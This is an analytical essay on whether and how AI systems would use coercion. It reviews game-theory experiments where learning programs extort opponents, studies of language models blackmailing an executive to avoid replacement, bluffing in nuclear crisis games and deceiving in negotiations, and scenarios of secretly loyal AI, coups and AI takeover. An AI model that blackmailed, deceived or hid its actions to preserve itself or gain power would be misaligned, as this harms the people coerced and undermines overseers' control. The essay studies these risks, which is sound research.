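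Press and Dyson expected extortion to work best on a partner who adjusts toward a higher score without thinking about the extorter. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, every such partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94. A partner who realizes that the extorter might change strategy can refuse to cooperate and hope for a better offer. But refusing is futile if the extorter has left the strategy running unattended. Such an extorter doesn't have the credibility problem that Schelling described, because it can't back down.

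### What programs learn against a naive opponent

Press and Dyson used algebra to find extortion strategies. A program could also find them by trial and error if it could account for how its own play changes what its opponent learns, but most programs can't. A *naive learner* adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners usually end up defecting forever.

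In 2018, Foerster and colleagues built LOLA, a program that accounts for how its play will affect its opponent's next update. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA programs surprised the researchers by rediscovering tit-for-tat.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a program that looks further ahead. M-FOS picks a strategy for a whole repeated game, the opponent learns from that game, and the cycle repeats for 100 games in all. Its training rewards its total score across all the games, so it can give up points early to change what the opponent learns. In this version of the game, each player loses 1 point when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3.

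| Opponent | M-FOS's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Although nobody had programmed M-FOS to extort, it learned something close to Press and Dyson's strategy when it faced an opponent that always found the best reply. The two players' scores fell almost on a straight line that favored M-FOS, whose score averaged −0.71.

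M-FOS learns to extort because simpler strategies do badly. Its opponent would learn to defect whether M-FOS always cooperated or always defected. To score better than −1, M-FOS has to defect sometimes while its opponent keeps cooperating. The opponent will keep cooperating only if doing so raises its own score, and extortion raises it just enough.

Against the naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, but it averaged −2.14 because it adapted too slowly. This is closer to deception than to coercion, since complying was not the learner's better option. M-FOS's win over LOLA depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues trained it in two ways and reported the better result for each opponent. With the other training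 method, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is ordinary cooperation.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, repeated the experiment with a small language model that chose moves by writing a single token. Two naive copies earned 1.00 each. When one copy learned to shape the other, it earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five training runs. Again, the victim would have done better by always defecting. The researchers then changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation paid it the most, and the same method produced cooperation in every run. The opponent, whose rewards had not changed, earned 2.86. So whether shaping leads to coercion depends partly on the shaper's goal.

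Results are less consistent in larger games. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) tested a simplified version of M-FOS called Shaper. In a game about collecting coins, Shaper averaged 4.63 points per game and its naive opponent −3.35, although Khan and colleagues warn that simple tricks work unusually well in this game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes a whole series of moves, Shaper got 22.44 and its opponent 21.49, while two naive learners playing each other got 5.56 each. Shaper raised both scores by about the same amount, so it did not really extort its opponent.

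### When both sides anticipate each other's learning

Two players who both use a fixed extortion strategy get stuck at 1 point each, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. Extorters that keep learning can escape this. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trained programs against naive learners until the programs extorted them, then paired these extorters with each other. Both became cooperative. Each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and neither was naive enough to be exploited permanently.

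Groups that included both naive and learning-aware programs ended up cooperating, while groups with only learning-aware programs stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a program in the second kind of group never encounters an opponent that adapts slowly, so it can't learn that conditional cooperation increases its reward.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for programs with no built-in assumptions about how opponents learn. The programs played half of their 100-round games against each other and half against opponents with random fixed strategies, and had to work out from the moves which kind they were facing. This taught them to adapt during a game, which made them easy to extort. When Weis and colleagues froze one such program and trained a new one against it, the new one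 learned to extort it. But when two extorters trained together, they moved toward cooperation. The programs ended up in mutual defection if they trained without the varied opponents or were given labels that identified the opponent.

Two programs that pressure each other can also both do badly. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and whoever swerves loses a little. In the version Lu and colleagues used, each driver loses 100 points in a crash. LOLA usually drove straight to make its opponent swerve, which worked on most learners. When two LOLA programs met, they averaged −85.96 points.

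Extortion also scores poorly against a wide range of opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 204 strategies. Three pure extortion strategies outscored their opponents in at least about 85% of matches, but finished 200th, 201st and 202nd in total points. They averaged about 1.8 points a turn, compared with the winner's 2.94. The best strategies, which researchers had trained for high scores, extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. However, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind.

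### People against extorting programs

People can understand that someone is exploiting them, and they may care about more than points. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them that their opponent was a program. Each round paid a student €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 or nothing. Some students faced an extortion strategy, and others faced a *generous* one, which also rewards cooperation but never earns more than its partner in the long run.

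| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extorters earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did. The strong extorter could have earned about €0.37 a round from a fully cooperative partner. It got about half of that because people cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with extorters, compared with 67.7% of rounds with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated.

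For every ten percentage points by which people reduced their cooperation with the strong extorter, they lost 1.1 cents a round and it lost 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said equality had affected their decisions. Some may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating earned them more, but this can't easily explain why people cooperated twice as much with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives.

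In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations. They assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32, which differed in whether the program was extortionate or generous, whether students knew it was a computer, and whether they played 60 rounds or 500. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds. In that case it averaged 2.943 points a round, compared with 2.263 for generosity, and students' cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Longer play alone wasn't enough, because generosity still earned more over 500 rounds when students didn't know their opponent was a computer.

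Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. If so, an AI ruler might extort people more easily than a human ruler would. But the students may also have seen that resistance was pointless because a program wouldn't change its strategy. In that case, the advantage would be limited to machines that don't adjust their demands, and people would have a reason to resist an AI system that did. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The students also stood to lose only a few points, and few people would react the same way to losing their home.

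Whether people can extort each other also depends on the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a stable outcome, in which neither side would gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the researchers added a €10 bonus for winning. A system that valued dominance for its own sake would be in much the same position as the players with the bonus.

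### From two players to a population

The experiments show that a program can learn coercion from reward, without human examples or any desire for control. This happens when the opponent adapts but doesn't look ahead, and when the program's reward depends only on its own points. But the programs could only cooperate or defect. They couldn't persuade anyone, buy a machine to do the other player's job, or lock the other player up. The port system had such options, and threats were its best choice in only one of four cases. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a system with those options would choose extortion.

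Punishment is also unusually easy in the prisoner's dilemma. The extorter punishes by defecting, which earns it more in that round than cooperating would, whereas a ruler has to pay police and guards and hope they obey. Each player sees the other's last move without error, so nobody is punished by mistake, and the partner can't secretly do only part of what the extorter wants.

In other ways, the games make the ruler's task look harder than it is. When a partner stops cooperating with Press and Dyson's extorter, the partner loses 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73. If the extorter played the same game separately with a million people, one person who refused would still lose 0.91, but the extorter would lose only a millionth of its gains. People would have to refuse together to have the leverage that a single partner has in the experiments. They could do this by striking, which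 is one reason for a ruler to look for organizers first.

People have even less leverage over a ruler who can replace them. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to replace their partners. The 13 who used this power to extort them earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who didn't extort. The extortionists' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. A ruler can also share the proceeds of extortion with part of the population. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* found that people voted for representatives who made other groups contribute more than their own group did.

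Little of the work on learning programs involves groups. In *Leading the Pack* (2023), which extends Shaper to more than two players, total welfare in the prisoner's dilemma was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and fell when more were. Unlike people, these players could not form a union, flee the country or teach their children to hate the extorter.

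## Language models in simulated conflicts and societies

The learning programs described above could only cooperate or defect. A language model can also argue, lie, bargain or make verbal threats, and it has been trained on a great deal of writing about war, politics and crime. Researchers have put such models in charge of simulated inboxes, countries and towns. The results show when the models threaten others and, in a few cases, whether the threats work.

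### Blackmail with the other options removed

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in the role of "Alex," an email agent at a fictional company. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex then learned from company emails that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and would replace Alex later that day with a model that had opposite goals. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but most did at least some of the time. In one run, Claude made a compellent threat with an assurance attached: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

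| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%.

Anthropic had deliberately closed off the alternatives to making a threat. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. When the models had an ethical way to pursue their goals, they preferred it. When they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, none of them misbehaved. This fits the earlier argument that coercion is most useful when persuasion and trade have failed. But because Anthropic designed the situation, the rates don't show how often a system would end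 up in it. They also measure only whether a model sent a threat, not whether a real person in Kyle's position would have given in.

In a more extreme version, the models could kill the executive by canceling an emergency alert, which would be brute force rather than coercion. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived," according to Fortune (2025).

*Anthropic finds answer*, an article on the German technology site heise, reports Anthropic's statement that its newer Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 on, never blackmail anyone in the test. Haiku 4.5's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic trained that model and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas that resembled the test (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the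 Claude 4.6 models, which did not get that training.

A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog found other failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to a program's code. These are deception rather than coercion.

### Nuclear threats between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave models an opponent that could respond, which Kyle never had the chance to do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each model met each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Newer models have since replaced all three.

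On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then separately chose a *signal*, the move it announced, and an *action*, the move it made. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterward, so Payne could measure bluffing by comparing signals with actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its choices.

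At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne found 28 turns on which a model chose a limited nuclear strike or something more extreme and the opponent had a chance to respond; the opponent de-escalated after only four of them (14%). Elsewhere, Payne counts differently and gets 18% for the same level of escalation, and 25% when nuclear warnings and weapons tests are included. Opponents de-escalated at a similar rate after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" (77 of 285, or 27%). These figures alone don't show whether threats helped or hurt, since an opponent may also de-escalate without being threatened.

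The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the rules gave them little reason to. Territory decided the winner, and each turn the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap. A model that responded to a nuclear strike by pulling back would therefore lose even more ground if the opponent struck again. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders were told that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation." In terms of the compliance condition, these threats came with almost no assurance, because the rules penalized any side that complied.

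Payne concludes that nuclear weapons worked as tools of compellence in the games, because they gained territory even though they rarely made opponents back down. By Schelling's definitions, taking territory from an opponent that hasn't yielded is closer to brute force, and it means escalation could win a game without frightening the opponent. The count of 28 also leaves out every nuclear action that ended a game, since the loser had no next turn.

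GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation, and 21 games are too few to be sure how any model usually behaves. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

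### Threats against someone who can walk away

Unlike Payne's opponents, who had to keep playing, the other side in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) could refuse to make a deal. Two AI agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one agent to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. When told to use coercion, the agent also had tools to penalize the other. Without such instructions, the agent won its preferred slot in only 2.7% of runs.

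The preferred slot was worth 1 point and an acceptable slot 0.5. A costly slot or no deal was worth nothing. The last column of the table shows the highest average score each method could have earned if all its other runs had ended in an acceptable slot.

| Method | Won preferred slot | No deal | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
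| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |

Coercion raised the chance of winning the preferred slot about twentyfold, but coercing agents scored hardly better than an agent that always settled for an acceptable slot. Most breakdowns happened when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise, while the coercing agent tended to hold out for more until time ran out. The coercing agents had eight turns and the others had twelve, so some of these runs might have ended in a deal with more time. In the study's other settings, coercion generally had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception.

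The failed negotiations resemble the experiments in which people gave up money rather than cooperate with an extorter. But an agent that refused only missed a meeting, while a citizen who refuses a ruler has nowhere else to go, so a ruler's threats would probably fail less often. The coercive agents had also been told to coerce. An agent free to choose the method with the best scores would have lied instead, at least if nobody could punish it after the lie was discovered.

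### A population that could not resist

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) used a language model to write policies for influencing a network of 80 simple simulated agents. Every ten steps, the system chose one of six candidate policies. The constrained version rejected fear, exaggeration and very intense messaging, and weighed cooperation against the risk of manipulation. The unconstrained version selected policies only for cooperation and chose intense, fear-based messages aimed at the best-connected agents. Average cooperation was 0.873 without the constraints and 0.770 with them.

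This looks like evidence that fear works, but the result follows from the equation that governs the agents:

chance of cooperating = σ(−0.25 + 2.1 × p + 0.85 × e × s)

Here *p* is how inclined an agent already is to cooperate, *e* is how much messaging has reached it, and *s* is how susceptible it is. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with larger numbers giving higher probabilities. Exposure appears only once, with a plus sign, so for a susceptible agent with a given inclination, more messaging can only raise the chance of cooperating. This formula therefore made backlash impossible.

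The table shows the equation's results for an average agent, with p = 0.42 and s = 0.55. The last column subtracts an invented term, 0.2 × e², inside the parentheses to show what would happen if pressure also caused anger.

| Exposure | Chance of cooperating | Chance with the anger term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 2 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 (the maximum) | 95% | 12% |

With the anger term, a system that pushed as hard as it could would destroy nearly all cooperation. Real populations sometimes react this way, as when bombing in South Vietnam led to more guerrilla squads. We can't learn from the simulation which column is closer to the truth, because its designers chose the plus sign before they ran it.

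The choice of fear is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers designed 70% of the candidate policies to break the constraints, so the unconstrained system had many frightening options to choose from. The messages tried to influence the agents but didn't attach a penalty to disobedience, so they were closer to propaganda than to coercion. The study does illustrate that a system told to maximize cooperation will use manipulative methods if its model of people predicts that they work and nothing in its objective penalizes them.

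### Towns and fisheries run by models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let ten agents live together in a simulated town for 15 days, rather than giving them a specific conflict or task as in the experiments so far. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws, steal, punch each other and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. The researchers ran the town with each of four models and with a mixture of them, and kept everything else the same.

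| Model | Crimes | Survivors | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rapid rise until the town died out | 0 | A few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Steady rise for all 15 days | 10 | Moderate voting, with real disagreement |
| GPT-5-mini | Very few | 0 | No votes |
| Mixture | Quick rise, then a plateau | 3 | Heavy voting, often deadlocked |

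Grok's town died out within four days. The more orderly towns did not always have more survivors. All of Gemini's agents survived even though they kept attacking each other, while GPT-5-mini's agents were fairly peaceful but all died. These agents never voted, so they must have run out of energy. The results come from one run per town, although Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs looked broadly similar.

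The towns provide more evidence about violence than about coercion. Akkil and colleagues counted punches, thefts and fires, but had not yet systematically measured threats such as "vote for my proposal, or else." A punch might or might not have been an attempt to control someone.

The town also had no working system of punishment, because reporting a crime had no effect. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents and added penalties. In one of their studies, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Penalties didn't change the behavior of the agents that received them, and the median time after a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, a prompt had pushed the main offender toward crime. An agent that follows such a prompt may not weigh penalties, so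 this is poor evidence about how punishment would affect anyone who does weigh them.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a new version of *GovSim*, an older simulation in which language models share a fishery. Five agents wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round. In the harshest setting, the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 units, enough for four agents, so they might have to decide who got to stay. They could use brute force by passing a law that exiled someone.

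Across all the settings, 17% of the agents' proposals were laws that would visibly exile a particular agent, and 1.6% of those passed. The table shows how often a group in the harshest setting lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Exiled agents don't count as starved.

| Arrangement | Groups that lasted |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15% |
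| Majority vote, with more time to reason | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with a shared reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |

The dictator's advantage over majority vote was small enough to be due to chance. More reasoning and a reserve did equally well. All eleven groups that succeeded with more reasoning had removed somebody, but ten of the eleven that succeeded with a reserve kept all five members, and their agents hardly ever proposed exile. This supports the argument from the port example that a system's choice between force and sharing depends heavily on how much it can share.

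The wording of a choice affected agents' votes at least as much as its content. Rehm showed agents the same exile law in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview showed no effects. Giving voters the full program didn't close the gap. When the law would remove the voter itself, adding one sentence could raise approval from 2.5% to 91%.

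### What role-play can and cannot show

Results that change this much with one sentence are a poor measure of a model's goals, if it has any. A system that optimized for control would compare outcomes regardless of the wording, but the models in these experiments often didn't. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent in a similar shared-resource game the power to act last and, as "king," to take everything the others had left. Whatever remained doubled each round, so a king trying to maximize its own total would have let the pool grow back. GPT-4o did this and kept the pool going in every run. GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left, on average, and the pool collapsed almost at once, leaving less for the king as well as the others. Across the eleven models tested, adding a dominant agent cut the survival rate by as much as 87.3%.

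Kutasov and colleagues think Claude resorted to blackmail because it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters behave in the text it had learned from. In their view, it did this because its safety training had covered mostly ordinary chats. This explanation doesn't involve optimization either. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fiction about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. With a larger set of such stories and documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

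If this is right, the 96% figure partly reflects how science fiction portrays AI. The results of Payne's games may likewise reflect Cold War books and films, since the two countries and their leaders were modeled on the superpowers of that period. But an email would harm Kyle just as much whether the model sent it to continue a story or as part of a plan. Anthropic also found that Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it stated that the situation was real, so the behavior doesn't seem to depend on the model treating the test as a game.

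Training can change how readily a model coerces. Within a few generations, Claude went from blackmailing in nearly every run to not doing it at all, while its abilities improved. Coercion therefore doesn't follow automatically from being capable or having a goal. But a government that wanted a coercive system could presumably train one, and we could infer little about that system from the good behavior of today's commercial models.

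The extortion learned in repeated games is probably better evidence that a system optimizing for control would have a motive to coerce, because reward alone produced it. The language models are better evidence of how such a system could do it, because they can find a person's weak point in a large set of emails, write a threat, set a deadline and promise silence in return, all without instructions. A system with both the incentive and these skills would be more worrying than either kind of experiment suggests by itself.

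Whether a language model's threats would work on people is a separate question, and most of the targets in these experiments were other models or an equation. A more direct test would reward a language model for getting people to comply over many weeks, let it persuade, pay, lie or threaten, and record which methods it kept using. None of these experiments did that, and an ethical version could allow only mild threats.

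## Which limits on coercion advanced AI could remove

No government has replaced its soldiers, officials and workers with machines, and no AI system has ruled a country. Claims about such rulers rest on scenario analysis, which assumes certain capabilities and works out what someone could do with them. This is weaker evidence than a count of attacks after a shelling, because no observation can contradict a scenario before the time it describes. Adding detail also makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. A story with five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 17% chance of coming true. Scenarios are more useful for identifying what a ruler would still depend on if the assumptions held than for predicting what will happen.

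Human rulers who use coercion know too little about the people they rule, rely on enforcers who may refuse, need people's work, and make promises that people don't believe. AI might remove some of these limits for a state but not for an AI system acting on its own.

### Poor information

Reading everything that people say and write takes computing power. Suppose an AI system that has just seized power can process 10^16 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in six months. This was a guess about the computers of one leading developer. It assumes they could train a model on 2 × 10^15 tokens in that time, and that reading a token takes a fifth as much computing power as training on one. Six months contain 259,200 minutes, so with 8 billion people to monitor, the system could process

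10^16 / (8 × 10^9 × 259,200) ≈ 4.8 tokens per person per minute

Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 15 tokens a minute, averaged over 24 hours. The system could therefore read about a third of what people said and none of what they wrote.

The guess now looks low. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's volume at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.9 × 10^16 in six months. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that an earlier total mostly reflected computing effort rather than real use. Computing effort is the relevant measure here, although many of these tokens may have been processed by small models that would be poor at surveillance.

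The world has far more capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold so far equal more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-center chip. The last column of the table assumes that each H100 running a capable model could read 1,000 tokens a second, though the real speed depends heavily on the model.

| People monitored | Tokens per person per minute, original guess | Google's 2026 volume | 15 million H100s |
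|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (8 billion) | 5 | 9 | 110 |
| One person in ten | 48 | 93 | 1,100 |
| A country of 100 million | 390 | 740 | 9,000 |

An AI system that took over one company would not reach the figures in the last column, because the top labs don't use much of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the system's budget grew that fast, 5 tokens would become about 30 in two years.

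A ruler could also monitor some people more closely than others. Suppose a small model that needs a hundredth of the computing power per token scans all 15 tokens a minute from each person. Under the original guess, this would use only 0.15 of the 4.8 tokens available per person. The remaining computing power would let a large model read more than 460 tokens a minute from each person in the most suspicious 1%, which is faster than anyone talks. But the small model would choose the 1%, and careful plotters would try to sound innocuous to it.

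Computing power is a weak limit on surveillance, but someone still has to collect what people say and write. People can make that harder by writing on paper or talking in a field. A state already has cameras, phone records and police, so AI could make it much easier for the state to learn what people do, though false alarms and self-censorship would remain. An AI system without a state would have to build its own surveillance network or take over existing ones while people were trying to disconnect it.

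Learning what people think is harder. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that machine learning or brain imaging may soon greatly improve lie detection, which could help a regime exclude officials who aren't true believers. A reliable lie detector would solve much of the dictator's dilemma, but it would have to work on people who have strong reasons to practice beating it.

### Enforcers who may refuse

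*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, examines what could happen if machines replaced enforcers. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and can run robots that do everything soldiers do. People's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power, but AI systems could be loyal to one person. Two factors in the earlier formula for whether a soldier shoots, having neighbors in the crowd and fearing the next government, would not apply to a robot.

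One of Forethought's coup scenarios doesn't require anyone to plot in advance. During a confrontation with a rival power, a military rushes to buy robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority, and the robots later follow an illegal order from the head of state. The head of state wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out.

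Machines could check a leader's power better than soldiers if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, buying military systems from several developers, and dividing control so that no one person commands enough machines to stage a coup. But a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal.

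Replacing soldiers also makes the ruler depend on whoever builds, updates and protects the machines. In another scenario, the head of a national AI project has each generation of AI make the next one secretly loyal to him. The military deploys drones and tanks that run on these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the robots surround the White House. Human armies can collapse suddenly too, but usually after some visible hesitation, while robots that shared a hidden loyalty or a software flaw could all change sides in a second.

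AI could remove a ruler's need for thousands of willing enforcers without making the ruler safe. Citizens would still lose a lot, because a ruler can watch or bribe a few dozen engineers much more easily than a whole army, and might eventually automate the engineers' jobs as well.

An AI system acting on its own could use copies of itself as enforcers. The copies would probably share its goals, but it would first need robots for them to control. Forethought describes one way it could get robots, in which people might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and the systems could later take power from those people. Until it had robots, the AI would depend on human enforcers as much as any dictator does.

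### Dependence on people's labor

Forethought expects strikes to be much less effective if AI can replace the strikers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour if manufacturers scaled up production. Forethought also argues that a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, like one that gets it from oil, has less financial reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

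Automation would remove the losses that make coercion inefficient, such as those caused when the miners stopped reporting cracks in the roof. But it would remove a main reason to coerce people too, as in the port example. A ruler with an automated economy would mainly want people not to interfere, and could pay them a small income or lock them up. A human ruler might still want admirers or servants, whom machines couldn't fully replace.

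The transition to robot labor could be more coercive than the period after it. Rodriguez, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a possible stage before robots are good enough, in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Threats would be unusually effective for this kind of work because the AI would supply the expertise and the phone's camera could check whether a worker had done each step.

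Kokotajlo expects this path to lead by default to an AI takeover and human extinction, because AI could pursue its goals better without people. He puts the chance of a better outcome at roughly 25% to 30%. Killing people because they are in the way differs from killing them to win power, and whether mass killing would help an AI system win power is disputed.

The argument that killing people would help an AI system take over is that dead people can't resist, either during the takeover or in the dangerous months afterward. Even a small advantage could matter to a system that values human survival at a thousandth of what it expects to gain from power. If its takeover were already very likely to succeed, such a system would choose to kill people whenever this raised its chance of success by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

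However, the system might need loyal people for physical tasks its robots couldn't yet do. Killing a large share of humanity is also difficult, and an attempt could make enemies of people who would otherwise have waited or cooperated, much as American bombing in Vietnam strengthened the Viet Cong.

Both arguments can be right at different times. An AI system with few robots would lose a lot by killing its human workers. One with robot armies and complete surveillance would have little to fear from people, so killing them would add little to its security. The danger may be greatest in between, when the system no longer needs people but they could still hurt it. Nobody knows whether there would be such a period or how long it would last.

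### Promises that people don't believe

AI could make a ruler's assurances less convincing. Rulers sometimes keep promises because they will need the same people again, and automation weakens that reason. Forethought points out that someone who took power with human help could later replace even their closest allies with AI.

Potential allies might anticipate that they will become replaceable, and refuse to help a would-be ruler take power. Suppose an officer values staying out of a coup at 30 and a senior post under the new ruler at 100. The coup has a 60% chance of success, and failure is worth nothing to the officer. If the ruler is certain to keep the promise of a post, helping is worth 60. If the officer thinks the chance of that is below 50%, helping is worth less than 30, so the officer refuses. Such refusals can prevent a coup only while the would-be ruler still needs officers, and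 only if the officers realize how replaceable they will be.

AI might also make a ruler's promises binding. A later version of the 80,000 Hours profile suggests that techniques such as digital error correction could keep an AI system's goals constant over time. A ruler could put such a system in charge of punishment, order it to spare everyone who obeys, and give up the power to change it. Both the threat of punishment and the promise to spare the obedient would then be credible.

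But people would need to be able to check the system. Forethought says auditors looking for secret loyalties need access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally its code. Even then, it says, they might miss them. A dictator is unlikely to give citizens that access. The ruler would also have to accept the system's mistakes, since anyone able to correct them could break the promise.

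An AI system acting on its own would have similar trouble. It could build a reputation by keeping small promises, but people would know that it might need them less every month. The closer it came to not needing them at all, the less they could rely on its past honesty to predict what it would do next. The system would have a reason to hide how close it was, and people who suspected this would have a reason to resist early.

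### Why totalitarian regimes ended

A brutal regime might still not last even if all these limits were removed. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths to the twentieth century's brutal regimes, but argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. People didn't want to change, so the regimes threatened them harshly and made the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale. They imprisoned or killed people who couldn't change, such as those with aristocratic parents.

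If Caplan is right, a ruler who only wanted to stay in power would need far less violence than Stalin used. An AI system with a detailed plan for how everyone should live might need much more, unless it could persuade them.

In an excerpt on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan explains the end of these regimes mainly by war and succession. Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Future leaders may lose faith in the system if they see how people live in freer countries, but a regime that keeps them from seeing this risks falling behind its rivals. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem, and about world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with.

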